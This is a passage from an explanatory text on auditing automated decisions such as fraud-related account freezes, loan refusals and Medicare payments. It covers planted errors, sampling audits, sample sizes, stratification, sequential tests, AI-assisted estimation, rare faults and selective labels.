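Suppose the example company takes 200 past freezes that it knows were wrong, changes the names and dates, and adds them to the reviewers' queue over a month. Reviewers lift 140 and confirm 60, so the estimated catch rate is 140/200 = 70%. The usual approximate 95% interval is

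0.70 ± 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 200) = 0.70 ± 0.064

or 63.6% to 76.4%. If the company repeated the test many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. The formula treats the 200 results as independent, so the interval is too narrow if a few reviewers handled most of the cases.

The company's assumed catch rate of 80% lies outside the interval. At 70%, reviewers who looked at every freeze would miss 518 wrong ones a day instead of 346. The expected benefit of an average review would fall from €16 to €14, or to €9.50 after allowing for reviewers who wrongly unfreeze 1% of correctly frozen accounts. A review costs €10, so it would no longer quite pay for itself. A review would break even at a catch rate of 72.5%, which is inside the interval, so the company would need more planted cases to determine whether reviews pay for themselves.

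The 200 reviews cost about €2,000 at 20 minutes each. Reviewers normally phone the customer, so a colleague has to play the customer. Otherwise, reviewers will soon recognise the cases with no one to call. The known errors are likely to come from customers who complained and could prove their case, so reviewers may do worse on wrong freezes where the proof is harder to find.

The company should plant correct freezes too, because a reviewer who lifted every freeze would score 100% on the wrong ones. But 200 correct freezes would be too few to tell whether reviewers wrongly lift 1% or 2% of them, since the expected number lifted would be only two or four.

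### Reading the override rate

The override rate, the share of machine outputs that reviewers change, combines three quantities. If *e* is the error rate of the freezes, *c* the catch rate and *f* the share of correct freezes that reviewers wrongly lift, then

override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Very different situations can therefore produce the same rate. In each row below, reviewers lift about 2% of the company's 17,280 daily freezes.

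| | Error rate of freezes | Catch rate | Correct freezes lifted | Wrong freezes left per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good model, careful reviewers | 2% | 90% | 0.2% | 35 |
| Poor model, idle reviewers | 10% | 20% | 0% | 1,382 |
| Poor model, reviewers who guess | 10% | 2% | 2% | 1,693 |

So a rate of 2% doesn't prove that the model is good or that the reviewers are idle. Planted errors would distinguish the first row from the other two, because careful reviewers would correct 90% of them and idle reviewers only 20%.

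A high override rate is just as ambiguous. The AI had recommended refusing 60.9% of the loans in the Chinese data, and the officers approved them anyway, with the mixed results described above. Judges also override algorithms often, according to the research reviewed in *Man and machine* (2026), but only some of them do better than the algorithm. Green notes that some official guidance treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the decision is really automated. If a company responds by setting a minimum override rate, it will learn little, because reviewers can meet the target by lifting freezes at random.

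## Designing a sampling audit

Planted errors show how well reviewers catch the machine's mistakes, but not how many mistakes it makes, because the company picks the planted cases itself. To estimate that number, the company needs a sampling audit, which has seven steps:

1. Define a wrong decision in terms that an auditor can apply. A freeze might be wrong if the account holder made the suspicious payments herself.
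2. List the decisions to draw from, such as every freeze in November.
3. Divide the list into strata, which are groups that the auditors sample separately, such as freezes and declines.
4. Draw cases at random from each stratum. The draw should come after the decisions, so that nobody can take special care over the chosen cases.
5. Have reviewers judge each case without seeing the software's score or decision.
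6. Estimate the error rate of each stratum, then combine the strata.
7. Act if the result crosses a limit that the company set before the draw.

### Definitions, lists and blind judgement

The definition of an error has to cover cases that the auditors can't resolve. Suppose they check 400 freezes, find 40 wrong and can't resolve another 30 because they can't reach the customers. The error rate is 10% if those 30 count as correct and 17.5% if they count as wrong. Someone who decides how to count them after seeing the results can pick the more convenient figure.

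Auditors should sample from the log of decisions, not from the accounts that are frozen today. A freeze that lasts ten days is ten times as likely to appear in a snapshot as one that lasts a day, so a snapshot underrepresents customers who quickly proved their innocence.

The company must also decide whether to audit the software's original freezes or only those left after human review. In the earlier example, 192 reviewers corrected 829 of the day's 1,728 wrong freezes. An audit of the original freezes would find about 10% wrong, which is the software's error rate. An audit of the freezes left after review would find about 5.5% wrong, and these are the errors that still affect customers.

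Hiding the software's decision from auditors reduces automation bias, but auditors who receive only frozen accounts will know the decision anyway. The company can mix in accounts that it left open, which also lets it check for missed fraud. It should wait a few weeks before the auditors start, because a cardholder may not report a theft until she reads her statement.

### How many cases to check

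The sample size depends on how precise the estimate has to be. If a share *p* of all freezes are wrong, the error rate in a random sample of *n* freezes varies around *p* with a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). As in the test with planted errors, the margin of error *e* is a multiple of the standard error:

*e* = *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Squaring both sides and solving for *n* gives

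*n* = *z*² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *e*²

If the error rate is near 10%, the example company needs to review 384 freezes (1.96² × 0.10 × 0.90 / 0.03²) to estimate it within 3 percentage points at 95% confidence. At 20 minutes and €10 each, the reviews take 128 hours and cost €3,840.

The formula requires a guess at the error rate that the audit is supposed to find. The company can use last year's result or a small pilot. If it has neither, 50% is the safe choice because it gives the largest sample.

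| Expected error rate | Cases for a margin of 3 points | Cases for a margin of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 203 | 1,825 |
| 10% | 384 | 3,457 |
| 20% | 683 | 6,147 |
| 50% | 1,067 | 9,604 |

Cutting the margin of error to a third takes nine times as many cases. The formula also becomes unreliable when faults are so rare that the sample contains only a few.

The total number of freezes, *N*, doesn't appear in the formula. If 10% of the freezes on a list are wrong, a random draw has a 10% chance of picking a wrong one, whether the list has ten thousand entries or ten million. The list's length matters only when the sample covers a large share of it, leaving less of it unknown. The sample size corrected for length is *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)/*N*), which gives 376 for one day's 17,280 freezes and 384 for a year's 6.3 million.

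A small lender with 1,000 refusals a year would need to audit 278 of them, more than a quarter. Auditing therefore takes less work per decision as a company grows, whereas the work of reviewing every case rises with volume, so Clyde's objection that review stays at a human scale has much less force against audits.

A sample from one day can estimate only that day's error rate, which a burst of stolen passwords could make unusual. To estimate the error rate for a month, the company should spread the 384 cases over the month.

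### Strata and weights

Suppose the company audits 400 freezes and 400 declines from the same day.

| Stratum | Decisions per day | Checked | Wrong | Error rate | Estimated wrong per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freezes | 17,280 | 400 | 40 | 10% | 1,728 |
| Declines | 1,728,000 | 400 | 20 | 5% | 86,400 |
| Both | 1,745,280 | 800 | 60 | 5.05% | 88,128 |

The overall error rate is 88,128 / 1,745,280 = 5.05%. Dividing the 60 wrong cases by the 800 checked gives 7.5%, which is misleading because freezes are half the sample but only 1% of the decisions. A 7.5% rate would mean about 131,000 wrong decisions that day, an overestimate of nearly 43,000. To avoid this, the company has to weight each stratum's error rate by that stratum's share of all decisions.

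The margin on the weighted rate is 2.1 points, so the true number of wrong decisions could plausibly be from 51,000 to 125,000 a day. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the declines. Equal samples make the total less precise, but they give a usable estimate of the error rate among freezes, which do far more harm per case. Checking 789 declines and 11 freezes would give the most precise total, with a margin of 1.5 points, but 11 freezes are too few to estimate that rate usefully. A simple random sample of 800 adverse decisions would include only about eight.

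Approvals could form a third stratum, in which a wrong decision is a missed fraud. They make up 99% of all decisions and very few are wrong, so the auditors would need a much larger sample or a way to focus on the riskier ones.

### Setting the limit and writing it down

An estimate has a margin of error, so the company has to choose how to compare it with the limit. Suppose the limit for freezes is 12%, and the audit finds 10% with a margin of 2.9 points. If the rule is to act when the estimate exceeds 12%, the company does nothing. If the rule is to act unless the audit shows that the rate is below 12%, the company must act or check more cases, because the interval runs up to 12.9%. The second rule is better for customers, since a company can't pass by auditing too few cases. If the true rate is 10%, the company would need to audit about 865 cases to bring the top of the interval down to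 12%.

The UK's data protection regulator expects organisations to settle such matters beforehand. The page of its audit toolkit on human review, ICO's *Human review*, asks for a documented test plan that sets out:

- what the reviewers will test, and against which criteria
- how they will draw the sample, and how many cases it will contain
- how accurate the system should be, and how far it may fall short
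- how the organisation will check that errors stay within that tolerance.

Organisations should also document how human reviewers test the system for statistical accuracy and bias, log each override with the reason for it, and report the test results to senior management. The toolkit doesn't set a sample size or accuracy rate, so an organisation could follow it with a sample of 20 and an error tolerance of 30%, although it would have to show both figures to its managers and, if asked, to the regulator.

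The ICO suggests manual review as an optional measure if automated decisions fall below the acceptable level. The example company would need 960 reviewers at short notice to review freezes manually. A workable fallback might be to replace freezes with a €100 daily spending limit until it has repaired the model.

### Passing or failing a batch

Sometimes a company needs a yes-or-no answer instead of an estimate, for example when deciding whether to keep a new version of its fraud model. It can use acceptance sampling, a method from factory inspection. Reviewers check a fixed number of cases from a batch and pass the batch if they find no more than a set number of faults.

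Suppose the example company treats each day's freezes as a batch, checks 100 and passes the day if at most 14 are wrong.

| True error rate | Chance that the day passes |
|---|---|
| 10% | 93% |
| 15% | 46% |
| 20% | 8% |

The plan separates days with a 10% error rate from days with a 20% error rate quite well, but at 15% it is about as likely to pass a day as to fail it. It also fails 7% of ordinary days, or about 26 a year. Raising the limit to 15 wrong freezes would cut these false alarms to 4% of ordinary days but pass 13% of the days with a 20% error rate.

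When a batch fails, the company can't easily review all 17,280 freezes the way a factory can inspect every item. It would probably return to the previous model and review only the freezes that share a feature, such as a new type of phone. Even when an ordinary day's batch passes, about 1,728 customers are still wrongly frozen out of their accounts.

### Stopping when the evidence suffices

If the first dozen freezes an auditor opens are nearly all wrong, checking another 88 would be wasteful. With sequential sampling, the auditor weighs the evidence after every case and stops once it is strong enough to support a conclusion. The statistician Abraham Wald devised the standard version in the 1940s.

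To distinguish an error rate of 10% from one of 20%, the auditor keeps a running ratio of the probability of the results so far at 20% to their probability at 10%. The ratio starts at 1. A wrong freeze is twice as likely at the higher rate, so each one doubles the ratio. A correct freeze has a probability of 80% at the higher rate and 90% at the lower, so each one multiplies the ratio by 8/9. To keep the risks of wrongly failing and wrongly passing a batch to about 5% each, the auditor fails the batch when the ratio reaches 19 and passes it when the ratio falls to 1/19. A batch can therefore fail after as few as five reviews, if all five freezes were wrong, or pass after 25, if all were correct.

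This takes roughly 70 cases on average when the true rate is 10%, and slightly fewer when it is 20%. A fixed sample with the same risks needs about 130. The saving shrinks when the true rate is between 10% and 20%, because the ratio then takes longer to reach a stopping threshold, so the company should also set a maximum number of cases.

Auditors have to set the stopping rule before they start. A manager who keeps checking an ordinary audit and ends it as soon as the result looks good will pass too many bad models. Sequential sampling is also a poor way to estimate the error rate. An audit that stopped because the first five freezes it reviewed were all wrong would suggest a rate of 100%.

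### Adding AI judgements to human ones

An AI model could judge all 17,280 freezes in a day for a small fraction of what reviewers cost, but its errors would directly affect the result. *PRECISE* (2026), a paper on evaluating rankings, explains that estimates from AI labels alone vary less but can be biased. Prediction-powered inference removes the bias by using a small sample of human-judged cases to measure the AI's error.

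Suppose people check 400 randomly chosen freezes and an AI model judges the same 400.

| | People: wrong freeze | People: correct freeze |
|---|---|---|
| AI: wrong freeze | 32 | 18 |
| AI: correct freeze | 8 | 342 |

The AI judges 50 of the 400 sampled freezes to be wrong (12.5%) and human reviewers judge 40 to be wrong (10%), so the AI overstates the error rate by 2.5 points. If it then judges 12% of the day's other 16,880 freezes to be wrong, the corrected estimate is 12% − 2.5 points = 9.5%. Because the 400 cases are a random sample, they give an unbiased estimate of the AI's average error, whether it is too lenient or too harsh. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the corrected estimate is unbiased for any sample size, assuming the human judgements are correct.

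The margin falls from 2.9 points with the human checks alone to 2.5 with the AI added. The gain is modest because the AI disagreed with people in 26 cases, and each disagreement makes the correction less certain. A worse AI can widen the margin. If it had wrongly objected to 72 of the 360 correct freezes instead of 18, the margin would be about 4.1 points, though the estimate would still be unbiased.

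The remedy is to give the AI less weight. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) multiplies the AI's judgements by a factor λ, both in the large sample and in the correction. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and with a suitable λ it is at least as precise as an estimate from the human checks alone. In the example, a λ of 0.6 gives an estimate of 9.7% with a margin of 2.2 points. Without the AI, the company would need about 730 human checks to get that margin, so the AI saves about 330 reviews, or €3,300.

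Developers of language models now use the method to find out which models people prefer. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 picked the better of two models' answers and matched the human choice 68.34% of the time. The researchers wanted to use these cheap judgements to estimate how often each model wins. Because so many were wrong, they trained classifiers to predict from the text when GPT-5.2 would agree with people, and used the predictions to filter its judgements.

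A high agreement rate doesn't make an AI judge useful, either. A program that called every freeze correct would agree with people 90% of the time but add no information, because the estimate would be the same as one based on the human reviews alone. An AI judge that relies on the same data as the fraud model could endorse nearly every freeze and add almost as little.

The sample that people review also has to be random. If a company sends them only the cases that are difficult for the AI, the errors they find won't represent its errors overall. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work on the method assumes a fixed sampling scheme, though some newer versions use earlier results to help choose which cases people label. A simple random sample is safer for a first audit.

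### The Medicare audit

One of the largest sampling audits checks payments by Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme for people over 65 and some disabled people. In its traditional fee-for-service part, private contractors pay claims from hospitals, doctors and suppliers. A person rarely looks at a claim before it is paid. Of the 24,974 billing lines for doctors' and laboratory services in the latest audit, the contractors had reviewed only 30 manually, according to the *2025 Medicare Fee-for-Service Supplemental Improper Payment Data* (2025) from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the programme.

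The audit, Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT), covers a year of claims, and its fiscal 2025 result covers those that providers submitted between July 2023 and June 2024. The auditors sampled 49,061 claims and included 37,651 in the calculation. They excluded the rest, which were mostly hospital claims, for example because the contractor had returned the claim or had not settled it in time.

The sample is random within strata. Most types of claim have about 100 strata, based on the service provided. CMS divides some of them further where a lot of money is at stake and providers' error rates vary widely, as with nursing facilities and home health care. The sample includes both paid and denied claims, so the audit can find claims that were wrongly denied as well as claims that were wrongly paid.

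CMS's *Improper Payment Measurement in the Medicare Fee-for-Service (FFS) Program* describes the next steps. The auditors ask the provider for the patient's medical records. If nothing arrives within 75 days (60 from the 2026 report onwards), they count the claim as an error, but they still review late records that arrive before the report closes. Nurses, doctors and certified coders compare the records with Medicare's rules and categorize each error. The contractors then recover overpayments and make up underpayments. Providers and patients can appeal, and the published rate reflects the final appeal decisions.

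The rate is a share of money, not of claims. CMS weights the sampled claims to represent all claims and combines the results for each part of the programme in proportion to Medicare's spending on it.

| Type of claim | Claims reviewed | Total payments | Improper share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital inpatient stays | 8,750 | $118.5 billion | 3.1% | 2.8–3.5% |
| Other institutions, including nursing facilities | 8,651 | $197.9 billion | 6.7% | 5.5–7.8% |
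| Doctors, laboratories and similar services | 11,600 | $114.1 billion | 8.4% | 7.6–9.3% |
| Medical equipment and supplies | 8,650 | $9.4 billion | 24.1% | 16.7–31.6% |
| All | 37,651 | $439.9 billion | 6.55% | 5.9–7.2% |

Medicare therefore made an estimated $28.8 billion in improper payments, of which $27.9 billion were overpayments. The rate was 6.55%, down from 7.66% a year earlier. The weights matter as much here as they do for the example company. Equipment and supplies account for 23% of the reviewed claims but 2% of the money, and weighting the four rates by the number of claims reviewed would give 10.4%.

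The programme must estimate the national rate to within 3 points at 95% confidence. By the simple formula, about 260 claims would be enough, but the programme samples 37,651. One reason is that claims vary greatly in value, so a few expensive mistakes can move the result. For a sample of that size, the formula gives a margin of 0.25 points, but the actual margin is about 0.65.

The other reason to use a large sample is to get rates for smaller groups of claims. From 1996 to 2002, the health department's inspector general ran the audit with about 6,000 claims a year, which CMS says was too few to produce rates by contractor, service or type of provider. CMS enlarged the sample when it took over the audit in 2003. Some breakdowns are still too fine to be useful, such as Wyoming's, which is based on 76 claims.

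US law also sets limits in advance. Improper payments in a federal programme are "significant" if they exceed $100 million, or if they exceed both $10 million and 1.5% of the programme's payments (CMS, 2026). For a programme the size of traditional Medicare, $100 million is about 0.02% of payments, so the programme will exceed the limit even in a good year. A company that wants to act whenever it exceeds its limit should set the limit as a rate it expects to meet in a normal year.

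Missing or insufficient records account for 65% of Medicare's improper payments, and treatment that the records showed to be medically unnecessary accounts for 15%. Most of the improper payments therefore don't prove that Medicare bought something it shouldn't have. CMS warns that the rate measures compliance with the rules and that not all improper payments are fraud. Counting missing records as errors gives providers a strong reason to send them, but it makes the rate a poor estimate of wasted money. If the example company counted every customer it couldn't reach as wrongly frozen, its error rate would likewise be a poor estimate of how many freezes were wrong.

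Changes in the rate over time can also mislead. The rate rose from 3.6% in 2008 to 12.4% in 2009, and nearly all of the increase came from errors of insufficient documentation and medical necessity. Both categories depend heavily on reviewers' judgement, so such a sudden rise probably reflects stricter reviewing more than worse billing. When an auditor changes the definition of a wrong decision, the simplest safeguard is to judge one year's sample under both definitions, so that readers can see how much of the change in the rate comes from the new definition.

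## What a sampling audit cannot show

The example company can estimate its error rate for freezes to within 3 points by checking 384 freezes chosen at random. But that sample will usually miss a fault that affects one freeze in a thousand, and it provides almost no information about a small group of customers. For refused loans, even checking every file wouldn't show who would have repaid.

### Rare faults

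Suppose a fault affects a share *p* of decisions. A randomly chosen decision is free of it with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* decisions are all free of it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The detection probability, which is the chance that the sample contains at least one case of the fault, is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

To reach 95%, the company needs (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, or *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). Since ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, about 3/*p* cases are enough.

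At the example company, one in 100,000 decisions is a wrong freeze. A random sample of 500 decisions has a 0.5% chance of including one.

| What the company looks for | Where it samples | Share affected | Cases for a 95% chance | Cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong freeze | All decisions | 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 | €300,000 |
| Any wrong freeze | Freezes only | 1 in 10 | 29 | €290 |
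| One particular fault | Freezes only | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | €29,950 |

Taking a separate sample of freezes solves most of the problem, but it would probably miss the fault in the last row. That fault affects 17 customers a day, or about 6,300 a year, yet a sample of 384 freezes has only a 32% chance of including at least one case.

A sample may contain no failures simply because it is too small. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes experiments on how AI models behave when their software tools occasionally fail. At the three rarest failure rates, none of the 90 sets of trials contained a failure. When the failure rate is 1 in 1,000, a set of 50 trials has a 95% chance of containing none, so these results were due to the sample size and are not evidence about the models.

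The 3/*p* rule also works in reverse. If the company finds no case of a fault in a sample of 384 freezes, it can be 95% confident only that the fault affects fewer than 3/384, or 0.78%, of all freezes. That could still be 135 people a day. *SignalCount* (2026) describes a service for estimating how many records match a description, and uses a similar upper limit at the 90% level so that an interface can show "fewer than" a number instead of zero. Audit reports should also give an upper limit when they find no cases.

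Auditors may miss a fault even when their sample contains it. The 2,995 freezes would include about 300 that are wrong for various reasons, and perhaps three that are wrong because of this fault. The auditors have to record why each freeze was wrong and then notice that three of the reasons match. If they recognise only 70% of wrong freezes, they need about 4,280 cases for the same 95% chance.

The best remedy is to sample more heavily where the fault is likely to be. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing platform Pinterest does this every day to estimate what share of views goes to prohibited content. Its software gives riskier and more widely viewed items a higher chance of selection, then weights each item by the inverse of that chance. If the example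 company sampled freezes on new phones ten times as often as others, each would count a tenth as much in the estimate. At Pinterest, using risk scores made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample, depending on the policy, without biasing the estimate.

Oversampling risky items can be overdone. In simulations by Dobi and colleagues, a moderate preference for risky items narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, but an extreme preference made it 2.9 times as wide as the moderate one did, because a few heavily weighted items dominated the estimate. Every item must also have some chance of selection. For wrong freezes, the fraud score is a poor guide for choosing cases, since the worst mistakes are those the model made with high confidence. Signs of an honest customer, such as a ten-year-old account or a recent flight booking, would be more useful. If these signs led to a group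 in which the fault affected 1 freeze in 100, the auditors would need 299 cases instead of 2,995.

### Small groups

A group that makes up 0.5% of customers accounts for about five cases in a sample of 1,067. Suppose 20% of the group's freezes are wrong, twice the company's average. Five cases would include no wrong freezes about a third of the time, and finding one would be very weak evidence that the group's error rate is above average.

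The company can treat the group as a stratum and draw 384 freezes from it alone. If its members' accounts are frozen as often as anyone else's, the group has 86 freezes a day, so the auditors would need four or five days of freezes. The company must also know who belongs to the group, and it may not know this for a disability or a religion. Pinterest breaks down one daily sample by country and other segments without drawing a new one, but that sample is much larger, at 10,000 to 100,000 items for each policy area. A 0.5% group would have 250 cases in a sample of 50,000.

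Testing many groups also raises the risk of a false alarm. If the company tests 20 groups at the 95% level and all have the same true error rate, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to differ by luck (1 − 0.95²⁰, assuming the tests are independent). A striking result for one group is therefore a reason to take a second sample from that group before concluding that its error rate is different.

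When a small group has too few real cases to audit, a company can create test cases by changing one detail in existing ones. For example, it can copy 3,000 past payments, change only the customer's nationality, and run both versions through the software without affecting anyone's account. If 60 payments lead to a freeze in one version but not the other, nationality affects the decision. Nobody has to review the pairs, and the company can generate as many as it needs for the smallest group.

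However, this test can miss discrimination that works through other data. A model that never receives a customer's nationality may still treat foreign customers worse because it penalises transfers abroad, and changing the nationality field would have no effect. Changing the transfers as well might create a customer unlike any real one. The test also can't identify which of the two decisions is wrong, so it can only supplement the separate stratum.

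### Faults that come and go

Suppose a faulty update raises the error rate for freezes from 10% to 20% for three days, until an engineer happens to replace it. The company wrongly freezes an extra 5,184 accounts. If it audits only the freezes made on the first day of each month, it will probably miss the problem entirely. Sampling 384 cases across the month barely helps, because the monthly error rate rises only from 10% to 11%, a change well within the margin of error.

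An alarm on the hourly number of freezes is a better defence. The company freezes 720 accounts in an average hour, and if freezes occurred independently, the hourly count would have a standard deviation of about 27 (the square root of 720). An hour with 850 freezes would then be very unlikely to happen by chance. Real traffic is more uneven, so the company would have to set the alarm's threshold from past weeks' counts, allowing for paydays and holidays. The alarm can't distinguish a faulty update from a wave of fraud, and it would miss an update that replaced correct freezes with the same number of wrong ones.

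The company can also detect problems by monitoring the software's inputs. Tocker (2022), in *Virtual Control Group*, a Meta paper on measuring errors in payment systems, observes that breakages in the data often come in bursts and recommends monitoring for them. If the "years as a customer" field is suddenly empty in a third of requests, the company can react before anyone has reviewed a freeze.

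An audit that runs every day can itself trigger an alarm. Pinterest alerts an employee when the weekly rate shifts by more than the minimum detectable effect, the smallest change it would detect in its samples 80% of the time, which is typically 5% to 6.5% of the usual rate. If the example company paid €4,000 a day for people to check 400 freezes, it could detect a change of about 2.2 percentage points from one week to the next. It would probably notice the faulty update, since the error rate for that week would average about 14%, but most of the harm would already have happened. The calculation assumes that each day's estimate varies independently, which Dobi and colleagues consider a best case.

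### Reviewers who misjudge cases

The calculations so far mostly assume that auditors judge every case correctly. Suppose instead that they recognise 70% of wrong decisions and wrongly fault 2% of sound ones. If 1% of decisions are really wrong, the auditors report

0.01 × 0.70 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 2.68%

Most of the reported errors are false, because there are 99 sound decisions to misjudge for every wrong one. The false share grows as errors become rarer. According to Dobi and colleagues, when 0.1% of items are true violations, a false alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of the measured violations false.

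The arithmetic is the same as for the override rate. With *e* for the true error rate, *c* for the catch rate and *f* for the share of sound decisions that reviewers fault, the reported rate *m* is *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*. Solving for *e* gives a correction that the epidemiologists Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

*e* = (*m* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

In the example, (0.0268 − 0.02) / (0.70 − 0.02) = 0.01, which is the true error rate of 1%. Whether the uncorrected audit figure overstates or understates the true rate depends on how common errors are.

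| True error rate | Wrong decisions caught | Sound decisions faulted | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.70% | 1.98% | 2.68% |
| 6.25% | 4.38% | 1.88% | 6.25% |
| 10% | 7.00% | 1.80% | 8.80% |

So the same auditors would overstate the error rate for declines if it were 1% and understate the rate for freezes at 10%.

The correction is accurate only if the values for *c* and *f* are accurate. If the auditors actually fault 1% of sound decisions, a reported error rate of 2.68% means that 2.4% of decisions are wrong, not 1%. If the company believes they fault 3%, the formula gives a negative error rate. To measure a false alarm rate of 2% to within half a point, the company would need about 3,000 decisions known to be sound. At low error rates, it may be cheaper to have a second auditor re-examine every case that the first one faulted, which removes many of the false alarms.

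*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how the formula fails when AI models do the judging. The denominator, *c* − *f*, measures how well a judge separates right from wrong, and the estimate becomes unstable as the denominator approaches zero. The risk increases when someone measures a judge's error rates in one setting and reuses them in another. On a set of biology questions, the denominator for one judge was 0.09 when it marked one model's answers and 0.38 when it marked another's. A comparison that used the error rates from one model for both favoured the wrong model with high confidence. In some simulations, the corrected estimates were worse than the uncorrected ones.

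Human auditors can cause the same problem. A new fraud model might make subtler mistakes than the old one, so auditors who used to catch 70% might now catch 40%. The reported error rate would then fall even if the true rate had not changed, and so would a rate corrected using the old catch rate. The company should therefore remeasure its auditors' catch rate whenever it changes the model, and do so separately for freezes and declines.

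### Automated checks of every decision

Software can check all 172.8 million decisions a day, so it has no sampling error. It is best at finding faults that someone can state as a rule, such as freezing an account over a fee the customer has already paid. A check for that fault would find every case in which the payment was on record, even if there were only one a year, but it would miss any fault its designers hadn't anticipated.

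An AI checker could search for less obvious mistakes, but finding none would be only weak evidence that there are none. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an AI judge that monitored software agents handling transactions. The judge recognised about a fifth of the known kinds of fault, and in one set of cases it flagged nothing at all. The correction formula can't adjust a result of zero. If a checker like this reports faults in 10% of cases, the true share could be anywhere from 29% to 56%, by a rough calculation that assumes no false alarms.

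Such a checker could still help customers. Suppose one catches 20% of the example company's wrong freezes and falsely flags 2% of the correct ones. It would flag 657 freezes a day, 346 of them wrong, and 37 reviewers could examine them all. Reviewing them would be a poor way to measure the error rate but a good way to find people to help, because more than half would be mistakes, compared with a tenth of freezes chosen at random. This assumes that the checker has information the fraud model lacked.

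### Outcomes that nobody observes

An auditor can often establish whether an account freeze was wrong by phoning the customer, but a call can't establish whether someone who was refused a loan would have repaid it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because past decisions determine which outcomes can be observed. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the term comes from a 2017 study of bail, in which judges' decisions hid the outcomes that risk scores were supposed to predict.

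The gap can be very large. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) reanalyses the records of a German bank that received 9,780 applications for consumer credit and accepted 4,000, of which 169 ended in default. The default rate among accepted applicants was 4.2%. Among all applicants, it could have been anywhere from 1.7%, if everyone the bank refused would have repaid, to 61%, if none would have. Both extremes are absurd, but the repayment records alone can't rule them out.

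A lender that tests its model only on people it accepted will usually overestimate how well the model performs. In a simulation by Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (*Fighting Sampling Bias*, 2024), a lender using its own records would expect about 1.4% of the loans its model approved to go bad, but the figure among new applicants was 21%. The size of this gap reflects the simulation's settings, in which 70% of applicants were bad risks, among other assumptions, but the researchers also found overoptimism in a real lender's data.

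Lenders can use reject inference, which means guessing how refused applicants would have behaved and training the model on the guesses. The gains are modest. Kozodoi and colleagues compared nine methods on a measure of how reliably a model ranks defaulters as riskier than people who repay, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ignoring refused applicants gave 0.798, the best method gave 0.817, and treating every refused applicant as a defaulter gave 0.668.

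They had more success judging a model than training it. Their method assigns each refused applicant a probability of default, randomly draws outcomes from those probabilities many times, and averages the model's performance over all the draws. On the same measure, its typical error was 0.011, compared with 0.123 when the lender ignored refused applicants. The lender needs a source for the probabilities, such as its existing score. In the simulations, using even a rather poor score was better than using none, but a lender can't check how poor its own score is without lending to some of the people it would refuse.

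An alternative is to report a range for the default rate among refused applicants. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, assumes a limit on how far the odds of default among refused applicants can differ from the odds among similar accepted ones. If half of the accepted applicants of some type default, and the odds can differ by at most a factor of two, then between a third and two thirds of similar refused applicants would default. More data on accepted applicants will not narrow this range. According to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), researchers can get a single figure only by assuming, among other things, that the recorded data explain who was selected. That assumption fails if a loan officer also relied on an impression from the interview.

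Payment companies face the same problem with declines. Tocker matched blocked transactions with allowed ones that had similar predicted risks, then used the allowed ones to estimate how many of the blocked ones were fraudulent. On a public set of card payments, the best version was off by about 3 percentage points on average and the worst by about 10. But in simulations where the model of fraud had the wrong form, 95% intervals contained the true value only about 75% of the time. The method is weakest for payments with the highest scores, where a company needs it most. If the software declines every payment above a score of 700, there are no allowed payments to compare with a blocked one that scored 950.

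### Approving a few refused cases at random

The most direct remedy is to approve some cases that the software would refuse and see what happens. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) reports that the German lender Kreditech granted 1,967 loans without scoring the applicants, and that these borrowers defaulted 1.7 times as often as its normally accepted customers. Kreditech could not have established that figure from its accepted loans alone, whatever statistical adjustment it used.

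The information is expensive. In the earlier illustration, 50 of every 120 declines for suspected fraud were wrong. Estimating that share to within 3 points would take about 1,040 random approvals, around 600 of them fraudulent, and would cost roughly €60,000 in missed fraud. The company could limit the random approvals to payments under €20, but it would then learn only about small payments. Tocker adds that product or regulatory constraints often rule out such experiments, and that the results arrive late. A lender also has to consider that a borrower may be worse off with a loan she can't repay than with a refusal.

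It may be cheaper to vary the chance of approval, making it higher near the threshold and very low for the highest scores, and then weight the results as Pinterest does. Mansouri tested the value of choosing cases carefully by hiding known loan outcomes and then revealing some of them. Revealing about 16% of the hidden outcomes at random removed 16% of the uncertainty about the model's largest errors, while revealing those that mattered most removed a median of 61%. A real lender would have to make those loans to learn the outcomes, so the saving depends on how much the chosen loans lose.

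Insurers can choose claims to investigate at random without approving any they distrust. Many investigate only the most suspicious claims, so they never learn about fraud that looks ordinary. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that a model trained on those investigations can learn the wrong signs of fraud. It recommends selecting claims at random, with probability proportional to their predicted risk. Most investigations would still go to suspicious claims, but a few would test whether the model was right to score ordinary-looking claims as low risk.

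### Customers whose cases nobody drew

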